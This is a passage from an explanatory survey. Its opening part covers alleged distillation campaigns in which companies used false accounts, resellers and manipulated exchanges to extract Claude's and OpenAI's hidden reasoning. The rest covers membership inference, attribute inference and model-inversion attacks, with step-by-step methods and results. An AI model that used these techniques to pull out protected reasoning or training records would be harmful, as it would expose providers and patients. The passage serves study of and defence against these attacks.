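The September counts cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million. Anthropic had given a much lower count for Alibaba in June. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarises a letter to US senators that reported nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba counts are compatible if traffic averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, which is below the reported peak of nearly 3 million.

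According to Anthropic, Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible answer and used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover reasoning that Claude's interface was designed to hide. Both companies also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies to the customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. The forwarded material included working passwords and internal company documents. A hospital that used such a service for its chat assistant could have sent patient letters to a company it had never dealt with.

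Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from intermediaries that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly ran its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers the reseller's purpose from its selection of models, which included only Anthropic's and OpenAI's and none of MiniMax's.

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Several independent clues of this kind would make a strong case, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic holds the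 logs. Shared resellers also make attribution harder, since an account alone doesn't identify the company behind a query. Some accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed mostly China-based actors in a memo of 23 April 2026. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

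The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after R1. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which might explain some entries, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period had ended. The advisory is also not wholly independent of the companies' complaints, since Caixin Global (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the investigation's main champions.

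In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation, using third-party routers to hide their origin, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models until the protected reasoning came out, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence.

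Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. In that warning, Beijing neither conceded nor rebutted the technical claims.

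### How much of China's progress it explains

The three US agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. They describe DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls adversarial distillation a strategic vulnerability that helps China stay closer behind the leaders.

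Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, is more sceptical. In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that some Chinese labs are hacking or jailbreaking commercial services and wants it stopped. He would call that conduct abuse, because distillation itself is standard industry practice. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

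Lambert also notes that one teacher's contribution is hard to measure. A developer might use GPT to create data for a small model that converts PDFs to text, use that model to produce a much larger dataset, and then train a third model from scratch on that dataset. It isn't clear whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. The campaigns raise a similar difficulty, since Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and study model design. Such help may speed up a company's work without adding any of Claude's answers to its training data.

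The volumes are large enough to matter because fine-tuning needs far less data than the initial training of a language model. OpenThoughts, the public collection from which Zhang and colleagues drew their problems, has 114,000 examples, fewer than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Its successor has 1.2 million examples, less than a hundredth of the figure for Alibaba. But an exchange may be a single grade or a failed attempt, so these counts don't show how much useful training data the companies obtained.

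Distillation alone can't explain how close the accused companies have come to the leading models. Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent, yet few of them have come close. The accused companies must therefore have other strengths, such as engineering skill and computing power. Just Security cites a lag of about seven months between Chinese and American models, which fits distillation because a company can't distill a commercial model until it is released. But imitating published research could equally produce that lag. Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require comparing two versions of the same model, trained with and without the collected exchanges, which only the accused companies could do.

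Whether distillation is essential matters for policy, because if it is, blocking it would widen the American lead. Lambert cites a counter-argument from the investor Kevin Xu that companies dependent on distillation may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead, and that cutting them off could force them to. Lambert worries that badly drafted rules would make Chinese open models legally risky to use in the United States, which would hurt American academics and small companies that have no immediate substitute.

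### Breach of contract, fraud or theft

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the campaigns violated their terms of service. Such terms generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. Lambert calls this a grey area because companies have seldom enforced the rule. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, and a company that bought transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have accepted the terms.

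A fraud claim would concern how the distillers obtained access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, and using these can be criminal however the model's answers are later used. Responsibility is hard to prove, since the reseller may have created the accounts and the AI company may only have paid for its service.

Trade-secret theft is the most serious accusation and probably the hardest to prove. US federal law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret but permits reverse engineering. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because providers summarise or encrypt it, but a court would still have to decide whether extracting it from a model counts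 as misrepresentation or reverse engineering. A claim based on trace inversion would be weaker still, because the attacker never obtains the hidden reasoning.

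## Telling whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's chest X-ray, and wants to know whether the hospital's classifier trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, state the problem as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
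2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set, and on tails they draw a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label. They can query the model and draw more records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Records that were in the training data and records that were not come from the same population, so an attacker cannot tell them apart from the records alone. An attacker whose guesses are right clearly more than half the time must be learning something from the model.

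The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues described, labels a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new images from CIFAR-10, and the attack's labels were correct 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members.

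A low loss can mean that the image was in the training data, or just that it is easy to classify. The model will classify a clear X-ray of healthy lungs confidently whether or not it was trained on it. The loss threshold can therefore rule people out, but it can't confidently identify anyone whose record was in the training data.

### Comparing models with and without the record

In 2017, Shokri and co-authors introduced reference models, which they called shadow models. The attacker trains these on data similar to the target's. Because the attacker knows which records each reference model was trained on, they can train another classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on those records from its outputs on others. They then apply that classifier to the target model's outputs. The attack accounts for the record's class, since pneumonia may be harder to recognise than a fracture, but not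 for how hard the particular record is to classify.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, makes the comparison separately for every record:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, with the target record in half of the samples.
2. Query each reference model with the record and note p, its confidence in the correct label. Convert p to log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve and raw probabilities don't.
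3. Calculate the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models trained with the record ("in") and for those trained without it ("out").
4. Query the target model with the record and convert its confidence to φ in the same way.
5. Calculate the likelihood ratio and call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height at φ of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose the hospital's classifier is 95% confident about each of two X-rays, which gives φ = 2.94 for both. The loss threshold would have to treat them alike. With made-up but plausible reference models, LiRA does not:

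| X-ray | Mean φ without the record | Mean φ with the record | Standard deviation (both) | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | About 1,900 |
| Routine | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | About 0.9 |

Suppose a model is 95% confident in its predictions for two X-rays, one unusual and one routine. A model that had never seen the unusual X-ray would typically be about 73% confident, so 95% is strong evidence that it was in the training data. Confidence of 95% is normal for the routine X-ray whether or not the model was trained on it.

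Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The third attack considers only the 10% of images that least resemble any other, and makes no confident guess about the rest.

| Attack | Correct guesses, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
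|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reference models with a trained classifier (2017) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA used 256 reference models here. At six minutes each, they take about a day to train, and the attacker can reuse them to test every record. An "offline" version trains only models without the target records, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to investigate. It estimates how often such models would be as confident about a record as the target model is, which for the unusual X-ray is about once in 20,000. Offline LiRA found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

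The attacker does almost all of this work on their own computers. The target model may receive only one query per record, and that query looks like ordinary use.

### Low false positive rates and base rates

Accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks, as the outliers-only row suggests. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else, which makes it right 50.05% of the time. An attack that does very slightly better than chance on every person can have the same accuracy, but would be useless in practice. They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

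How low the false positive rate must be depends on how many of the candidates are members. If π is the share of members, the reliability of a positive result (its precision) is

reliability = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% tests 10,000 people:

| Share who are members | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Reliability of a positive result |
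|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 1% | 10 | About 10 | 50% |

The coin in the membership game sets π at 50%, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be where members are rarer. For someone testing a whole town's population against the hospital's classifier, π might be 1% or less. At 1%, they would need an FPR of 0.001% to get back to 99% reliability. For someone who already knows that the target was a patient at the hospital, π is much higher.

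### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's strength, partly because the attacked models were unusually overconfident. When they recreated the original CIFAR-10 set-up, the model's average loss on new images was 71 times its loss on training images. Standard measures against overfitting, such as altering the training images at random, brought the ratio below 2. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large general collection, lowered it further.

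Earlier tests also chose the threshold for Λ by looking at the target model's scores on records whose membership the researchers knew. A real attacker has no such list and must take the threshold from the reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez did this, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%:

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | True positive rate | Reliability if 50% are members | If 10% | If 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
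| Original set-up | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The better-trained models were more accurate and harder to attack. The reliability figures are averages over many target models, and reliability varies widely between them. The 66.5% figure, for instance, has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so an attacker can't know how much to trust a positive result for any one model.

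The set of exposed records was also unstable. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images by vulnerability changed much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs, so an auditor can trust LiRA's ranking more than its exact list of flagged records. Some of the unstable flags were probably noise, but the instability doesn't protect a patient whose record the deployed model exposes, even if a retrained model would have exposed someone else's.

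### Cheaper attacks and incomplete records

The cost of reference models has led researchers to look for substitutes. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), from 2024, can work with only one or two. It divides the target's confidence in a record by the reference models' average confidence in it:

α = target's confidence / average reference confidence

The attacker also calculates α for a pool of other records. In the basic version, the membership score is the share of the pool whose α is no higher than the target record's. Comparing the target with this pool partly makes up for the missing models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) combines the same kind of comparison with LiRA's bell curves.

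Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tried RMIA on two openly available chest X-ray models. Their only reference model was a third X-ray model that someone else had already trained, so the attack required no training and could run on an ordinary computer. Its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, was 0.61 on one model and 0.65 on the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

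Those scores may overstate how well the attack identifies individual training records. The members came from one hospital collection and the non-members from another, and a model may be more confident about images that resemble its training hospital's, even if it never trained on them. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that a real attacker would face it too.

Other methods avoid reference models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes one that trains a separate model to predict how confident the target would normally be about a record of that kind. This takes much less computation, but may do badly where there are few similar records, which is often where the risk is greatest. Preen and Smith are mainly interested in auditing models for secure research environments, which hold sensitive data and require evidence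 that a model is safe before it leaves. Running LiRA on every candidate takes a lot of computation. In small networks, they found that simple statistics of the weights predicted LiRA's success better than the usual measure of overfitting did. Such statistics could help auditors choose which models to test properly, though they can't be used to identify which people a model exposes.

Some attacks work even when a service returns only labels. Members often lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members, so an attacker can measure how much a record must change before the model labels it differently. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach but studies the case where the attacker knows only part of the record. The paper's attack fills in the unknown features by minimizing the model's loss, then checks whether the completed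 record looks realistic. Members' completed records tend to look realistic because the model has learned from the full records. With 40% of the features missing, the attack's AUC was about 0.6. The attack needs the model's weights, so it is a greater threat to models that people can download than to those behind an interface.

Knolle and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker had only part of each record. For emergency-department records, the attacker knew little more than age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attacks were generally less successful, but some patients remained highly vulnerable.

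### Language models

Training a commercial language model 256 times is too expensive, so studies of language models used either weak attacks without reference models or strong attacks on very small models. It was unclear whether their poor results came from the attacks or from the properties of language models.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on sets of up to 50 million web texts. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack, since doubling to 256 barely helped. In the main test, they trained each model on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

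LiRA did better than chance on every model. Its highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and its AUC on the billion-parameter model was 0.553. Attack success showed no steady trend with model size when the training data grew along with the model, but larger models were more vulnerable when Hayes and colleagues held the data fixed.

Individual results were unreliable. For many texts in the training data, the chance that LiRA would call them members was close to 50%, so a different random seed could easily change the result. Longer texts and those used late in training were easier to identify. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 weren't. Half of the candidates in that test were members. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the flagged texts would have been members, assuming the same true and false positive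 rates.

These results fit the prediction by Morris and colleagues that the average record is hard to detect. They probably overstate how well an attacker would do against a current commercial model, which trains on far more text per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, instead of 20.

Several earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on much larger models. Hayes and colleagues explain that those tests broke a rule of the membership game. Developers seldom publish their training data, so the researchers treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. But newer text mentions new events and people, and may differ in style. A test can separate the two groups using these differences alone, without detecting membership. *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks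 for foundation models*, a 2024 paper by Das, Zhang and Tramèr, reports that such attacks did worse than a baseline that looks only at the text and never queries the model. When researchers drew both groups at random from the same data, attacks of the kind used in the earlier studies often barely beat guessing.

### Fine-tuned models

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) reports a finding by Duan and co-authors that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference than those with only general training. Fine-tuning sets are small, and developers often train the model on them several times. Hayes and colleagues found that repetition makes membership inference more successful even in general training. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to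 0.744. For a larger model trained on its whole training set ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Results for medical models vary. *De-identification is not enough* describes an attack on a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The classifier was trained on 8,066 notes with the identifying details removed, and the attack still reached an AUC of 0.79. Removing names does little against an attacker who has the rest of the note, because the model learned from the whole note. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports only limited leakage from language models tuned for medicine. The hospital can't infer the risk to its chat assistant from either result, so it would have to test the model it deploys.

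The finding that fine-tuning increases the risk is compatible with Jebreel and Sánchez's finding that transfer learning reduces it, because the two are based on different comparisons. For a hospital with a fixed set of images, starting from a pre-trained model can expose those images less than training from scratch. Once the hospital has fine-tuned the model, however, its own records are more exposed than the general data the model saw earlier.

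### Testing a whole dataset

Someone may care more about a collection of records than about any single one. A publisher, for example, might want to know whether a language model was trained on its archive. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) gives medical examples, such as the patients in a small study, at a single institution or with a rare cancer subtype.

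Testing whether a whole collection was in the training data is easier than testing one record, because weak evidence adds up. Averaging the scores of n independent records reduces the random variation by a factor of √n, while the average difference between members and non-members stays the same. An attack with an AUC of 0.55 on single records is nearly useless. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the collection was either entirely in the training data or entirely out of it, the AUC rises to about 0.90 for 100 records and above 0.99 for 500. An attacker who can learn almost nothing about whether a language model was trained on any one article could therefore still detect that it was trained on the whole archive.

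To interpret the average, the tester needs comparable records known not to have been in the training data. Articles published after the training cutoff aren't comparable enough, which is the problem that undermined the earlier studies. Comparability matters even more with a large collection, because averaging makes a small difference in style look as convincing as a real sign of membership.

One solution, which Wei, Wang and Jia proposed in 2024, is for owners to add random "watermarks" to their documents before publishing them. Owners can later compare the model's loss on the published watermark with its loss on others generated in the same way but never released. The published watermark was chosen at random, so a clear difference is good evidence that the model was trained on the documents. Owners can't use this method for documents that are already public.

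### How much membership matters

Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership tests can work and argues that they seldom reveal anything conclusive or damaging. He imagines Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age, job and postcode. For her to learn a secret with certainty, the data must meet two conditions at once:

- **Exhaustive:** The training set must cover the whole population. Otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. But if everyone is in the training set, finding that Neil is a member tells Alice nothing.
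- **Not diverse:** All the matching records must agree on the secret. If Alice finds two matches with very different incomes, she still doesn't know what Neil earns.

Few datasets meet both conditions, and a developer can make sure of it by training on only a sample of the population. Domingo-Ferrer adds that, in a review he wrote with Jebreel and Sánchez, no attack gave reliable results at reasonable cost against a model that was both accurate and free of overfitting. (He is also a co-author of their re-examination of LiRA, so the two critiques aren't independent.)

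The argument is strong against an attacker like Alice but weaker against the attacker in the membership game, who has the full record. Thousands of people may share Neil's age, job and postcode, but nobody else has his chest X-ray, so a match is very unlikely to be someone else's. The remaining doubt comes from the attack's error rate. However, few people could get the X-ray, and those who could may already know what it shows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* makes the related point that detecting membership isn't a privacy harm in itself, especially when the data are de-identified.

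Membership inference becomes harmful when membership reveals something the record doesn't, as when every training record comes from patients with one disease. Domingo-Ferrer himself allows for this case, which doesn't require the training set to include every patient with the disease. Knolle and colleagues cite a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An employer or insurer might hold such blood results without knowing why the doctor ordered them, and membership would reveal the reason. Even an uncertain inference can do harm. A positive result that is only 50% reliable still raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 50%, which may be enough to lose someone a job offer. Jebreel and Sánchez also accept that an unreliable result can single people out for further investigation.

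The other reply is that outliers can be far more vulnerable than the average record. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate averaged 4% across all records but reached 99.9% for some. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) describes research that found that, in models that generalise well, the vulnerable records were those with few similar neighbours.

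The medical audit by Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were far more exposed than the average suggested. The team trained 200 models on each of seven datasets, with standard precautions against overfitting, and found highly vulnerable patients in every dataset. Larger models exposed more patients. In a set of skin images, attacks on the smallest model reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patient, while attacks on one of the largest did so for about one in ten. That larger model had been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs and made much better diagnoses, so neither transfer learning nor good performance protected everyone.

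These figures are probably somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues show that when researchers draw all their training sets from one fixed collection, the models resemble each other more than they should, which makes members easier to distinguish. Knolle's team trained each model on about half of such a collection. The simplest correction would lower an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88, but it may overcorrect, because some of the variation between models does not come from the choice of data. With or without the correction, the most exposed patients remain far above the average.

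Knolle and colleagues found that the most vulnerable 1% of the emergency-department records contained 126% more records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than expected from their share of the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common than expected, and those from cancer patients 18%. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that group size explains part of this pattern, because a model has fewer similar records to learn from when a group is small. Differential privacy, which limits how well any membership test can do, reduced the risk to individual patients in the same experiments.

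## Reconstructing training data

A membership test starts with a record. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has only part of a training record, or none of it, and tries to get the rest from the model. Researchers have reported success at three quite different things: inferring one hidden field of a known person's record, producing a typical example of a class, and recovering an actual training record. These are easy to confuse because papers have called all of them "model inversion" or "reconstruction", but they do different kinds of harm. (Recovering what users send to a model after deployment is a separate problem.)

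### A gene from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) took a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details, and ran it backwards. Their attacker knows the patient's dose and some basic facts about the patient, and tries to infer which of three versions of the VKORC1 gene the patient has (G/G, A/G or A/A).

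1. The attacker lists every combination of inputs that fits the known facts.
2. They run each combination through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. They weight each combination by how common its values are in the population, and by how likely the patient's real dose would be if the model had predicted that dose.
4. They add up the weights for each version of the gene and pick the version with the largest total.

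As a formula, the total for version t is

weight(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

The sum runs over all listed combinations x that contain t. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) describes how far the model's predictions tend to be off, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of people with value xᵢ in field i. With made-up numbers, for a patient who takes 22 mg a week and whose other details are all known:

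| Version | Share of population | Predicted dose | Chance of a real dose of 22 mg | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40% | 36 mg | 2% | 0.008 |
| A/G | 40% | 29 mg | 15% | 0.060 |
| A/A | 20% | 21 mg | 40% | 0.080 |

The best guess is A/A, with 54% of the total weight, although it is the rarest version.

On real data, the attack identified the correct version of the gene for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for guesses based only on how common each version is. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better. The attack was about 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, and only that difference is a leak specific to the training patients. The rest of the gain comes from a general link between dose and gene, which anyone with similar data could have found without the model.

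### Comparing the attack with a statistical guess

Imputation is the statistical practice of filling in missing survey answers from the known ones. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses it to test attribute inference attacks. The test compares two attackers who have the same incomplete records and the same sample of similar data, but only one has access to the model. Anything the attacker without the model can infer is not a leak from the model, so the model's contribution is the difference between their results.

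A black-box attacker tries each possible value t of the hidden field, queries the model with the completed record, and picks the value that maximises

(probability of t given the known fields) × (model's confidence in the record's correct label)

The first factor, imputation, accounts for most of the attack's accuracy. Jayaraman and Evans tested several attacks on census data and Texas hospital records, with sex and race or ethnicity as the hidden fields. In three of the four settings, three attacks that left out imputation, or used only a crude version of it, were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. With imputation included, the attack was about as accurate as imputation alone.

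They then set a task closer to what an attacker might want, naming the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. They also built a white-box attack that finds the neurons whose activity best tracks the hidden value. The table shows the share of the 100 that each attacker got right, by how many similar records the attacker had.

| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
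| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with only 50 records does twice as well with white-box access to the model as without the model, because the model makes up for the population data they lack. With 5,000 records, the differences are within the margin of error. This is a privacy risk, but it applies equally to people who were never in the training set.

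### Searching for a face

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, moved from single fields to whole images. Their target was a face recognition model in which each class is a person. The attacker knows the class, such as a name, and looks for the image that the model most confidently assigns to it:

x* = argmin over x of L(f(x), y)

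Here f is the model, y is the class and L is the loss. The attack minimises the same loss as training, but it adjusts the pixels of an image instead of the model's parameters. It starts from an initial image, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Calculating those changes directly requires white-box access.

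However, an image can get a high class score without showing a recognisable face. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* to make images that look like random noise, yet a separately trained classifier assigned them to the intended class with more than 90% confidence. Because an image has so many pixels, the search can lower the loss in many ways that don't make the image look more like a face.

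Later attacks therefore search only among realistic images. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, first trained a generative adversarial network on public data. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network pushes it towards realism by trying to tell its images from real ones. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels:

z* = argmin over z of L(f(G(z)), y), and the reconstruction is G(z*)

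Every candidate now looks like a face, so the search only has to find the right one. This improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. The paper also proves that more predictive models are more vulnerable, because an accurate classifier needs a strong link between a face's features and its label, which the attacker exploits.

Even this search can work without confidence scores. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla and colleagues (2022) start from a point that the model already assigns to the target person. They query points on a small sphere around it and check which keep the label. They then move away from the points that lose it, which takes the search deeper into the class. Once the whole sphere keeps the label, they can use a larger sphere to go further. The final image reproduces the general appearance of the person in the training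 photographs.

The image the attack produces is still a typical member of a class, not a photograph from the training set. How much it reveals depends on what the classes are. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the image is a likeness of someone identifiable. The hospital's classifier has classes such as "pneumonia", so the same attack would produce an X-ray typical of many patients and identify none of them.

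With a generator, it is also unclear how much of the face comes from the target model and how much from the public images. Wen and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they gave the attacks a different public collection of faces, the results became only moderately worse, which suggests that the attacks do more than copy the public data. They also planted a black square in the corner of some of the target model's training images. Two of the attacks, including the one from *The Secret Revealer*, clearly reproduced the square, so they must have drawn on the target model, while others did not reproduce it at all.

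### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers had judged such attacks with a mixture of incompatible measures, or simply by looking at the pictures. Wen and colleagues propose a common definition: a reconstruction attack takes a model, plus whatever else the attacker knows, and returns a dataset of the same size as the training set. Without the size limit, an attacker could output every possible image, which would include all the training images and reveal nothing. Two numbers then describe the result:

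distance = average distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training record

coverage = (number of different training records that are nearest to some reconstruction) / (size of the training set)

Distance and coverage are both necessary, because an attacker who returned 1,000 perfect copies of one face from a training set of 1,000 faces would have a distance of zero but a coverage of 0.1%.

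None of the ten attacks the team tested reconstructed the training data exactly. The table shows the results of five of them against a classifier trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images. The Fréchet distance compares the full set of reconstructed images with the full set of training images, and a lower value means a closer match.

| Attack | Approach | Structural similarity | Coverage | Fréchet distance |
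|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face (2015) | Search over pixels | 0.023 | 54.8% | 337 |
| DeepInversion | Pixels, guided by statistics stored in the model | 0.153 | 22.5% | 235 |
| Revealer (2020) | Search within a generator | 0.162 | 38.3% | 93 |
| PLGMI | Generator trained with the target's labels | 0.161 | 18.5% | 85 |
| Inv-Alignment | Network trained to turn outputs back into images | 0.328 | 7.9% | 358 |

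The measures disagree so much that a paper reporting only one of them can make almost any attack look good. MI-Face has the highest coverage even though its images resemble nothing in the training set, because coverage counts the nearest record no matter how far away it is. Inv-Alignment scores best on structural similarity and worst on Fréchet distance.

For most of the attacks, coverage fell as the training set grew. PLGMI's fell from 60% with 2,000 photographs to 19% with 20,000. With more pictures of each person, the attack tends to return that person's general appearance, which doesn't closely match any single photograph. GPT-4o's judgments followed the same pattern. For each of 1,000 target photographs, it chose among reconstructions from models trained on datasets of six sizes. For Revealer, its most frequent choice came from the smallest dataset for 349 targets and from the largest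 for 54. Even these results overstate the attacks' success, because the researchers selected each candidate by comparing it with the real photograph, which an attacker doesn't have.

### Training text, word for word

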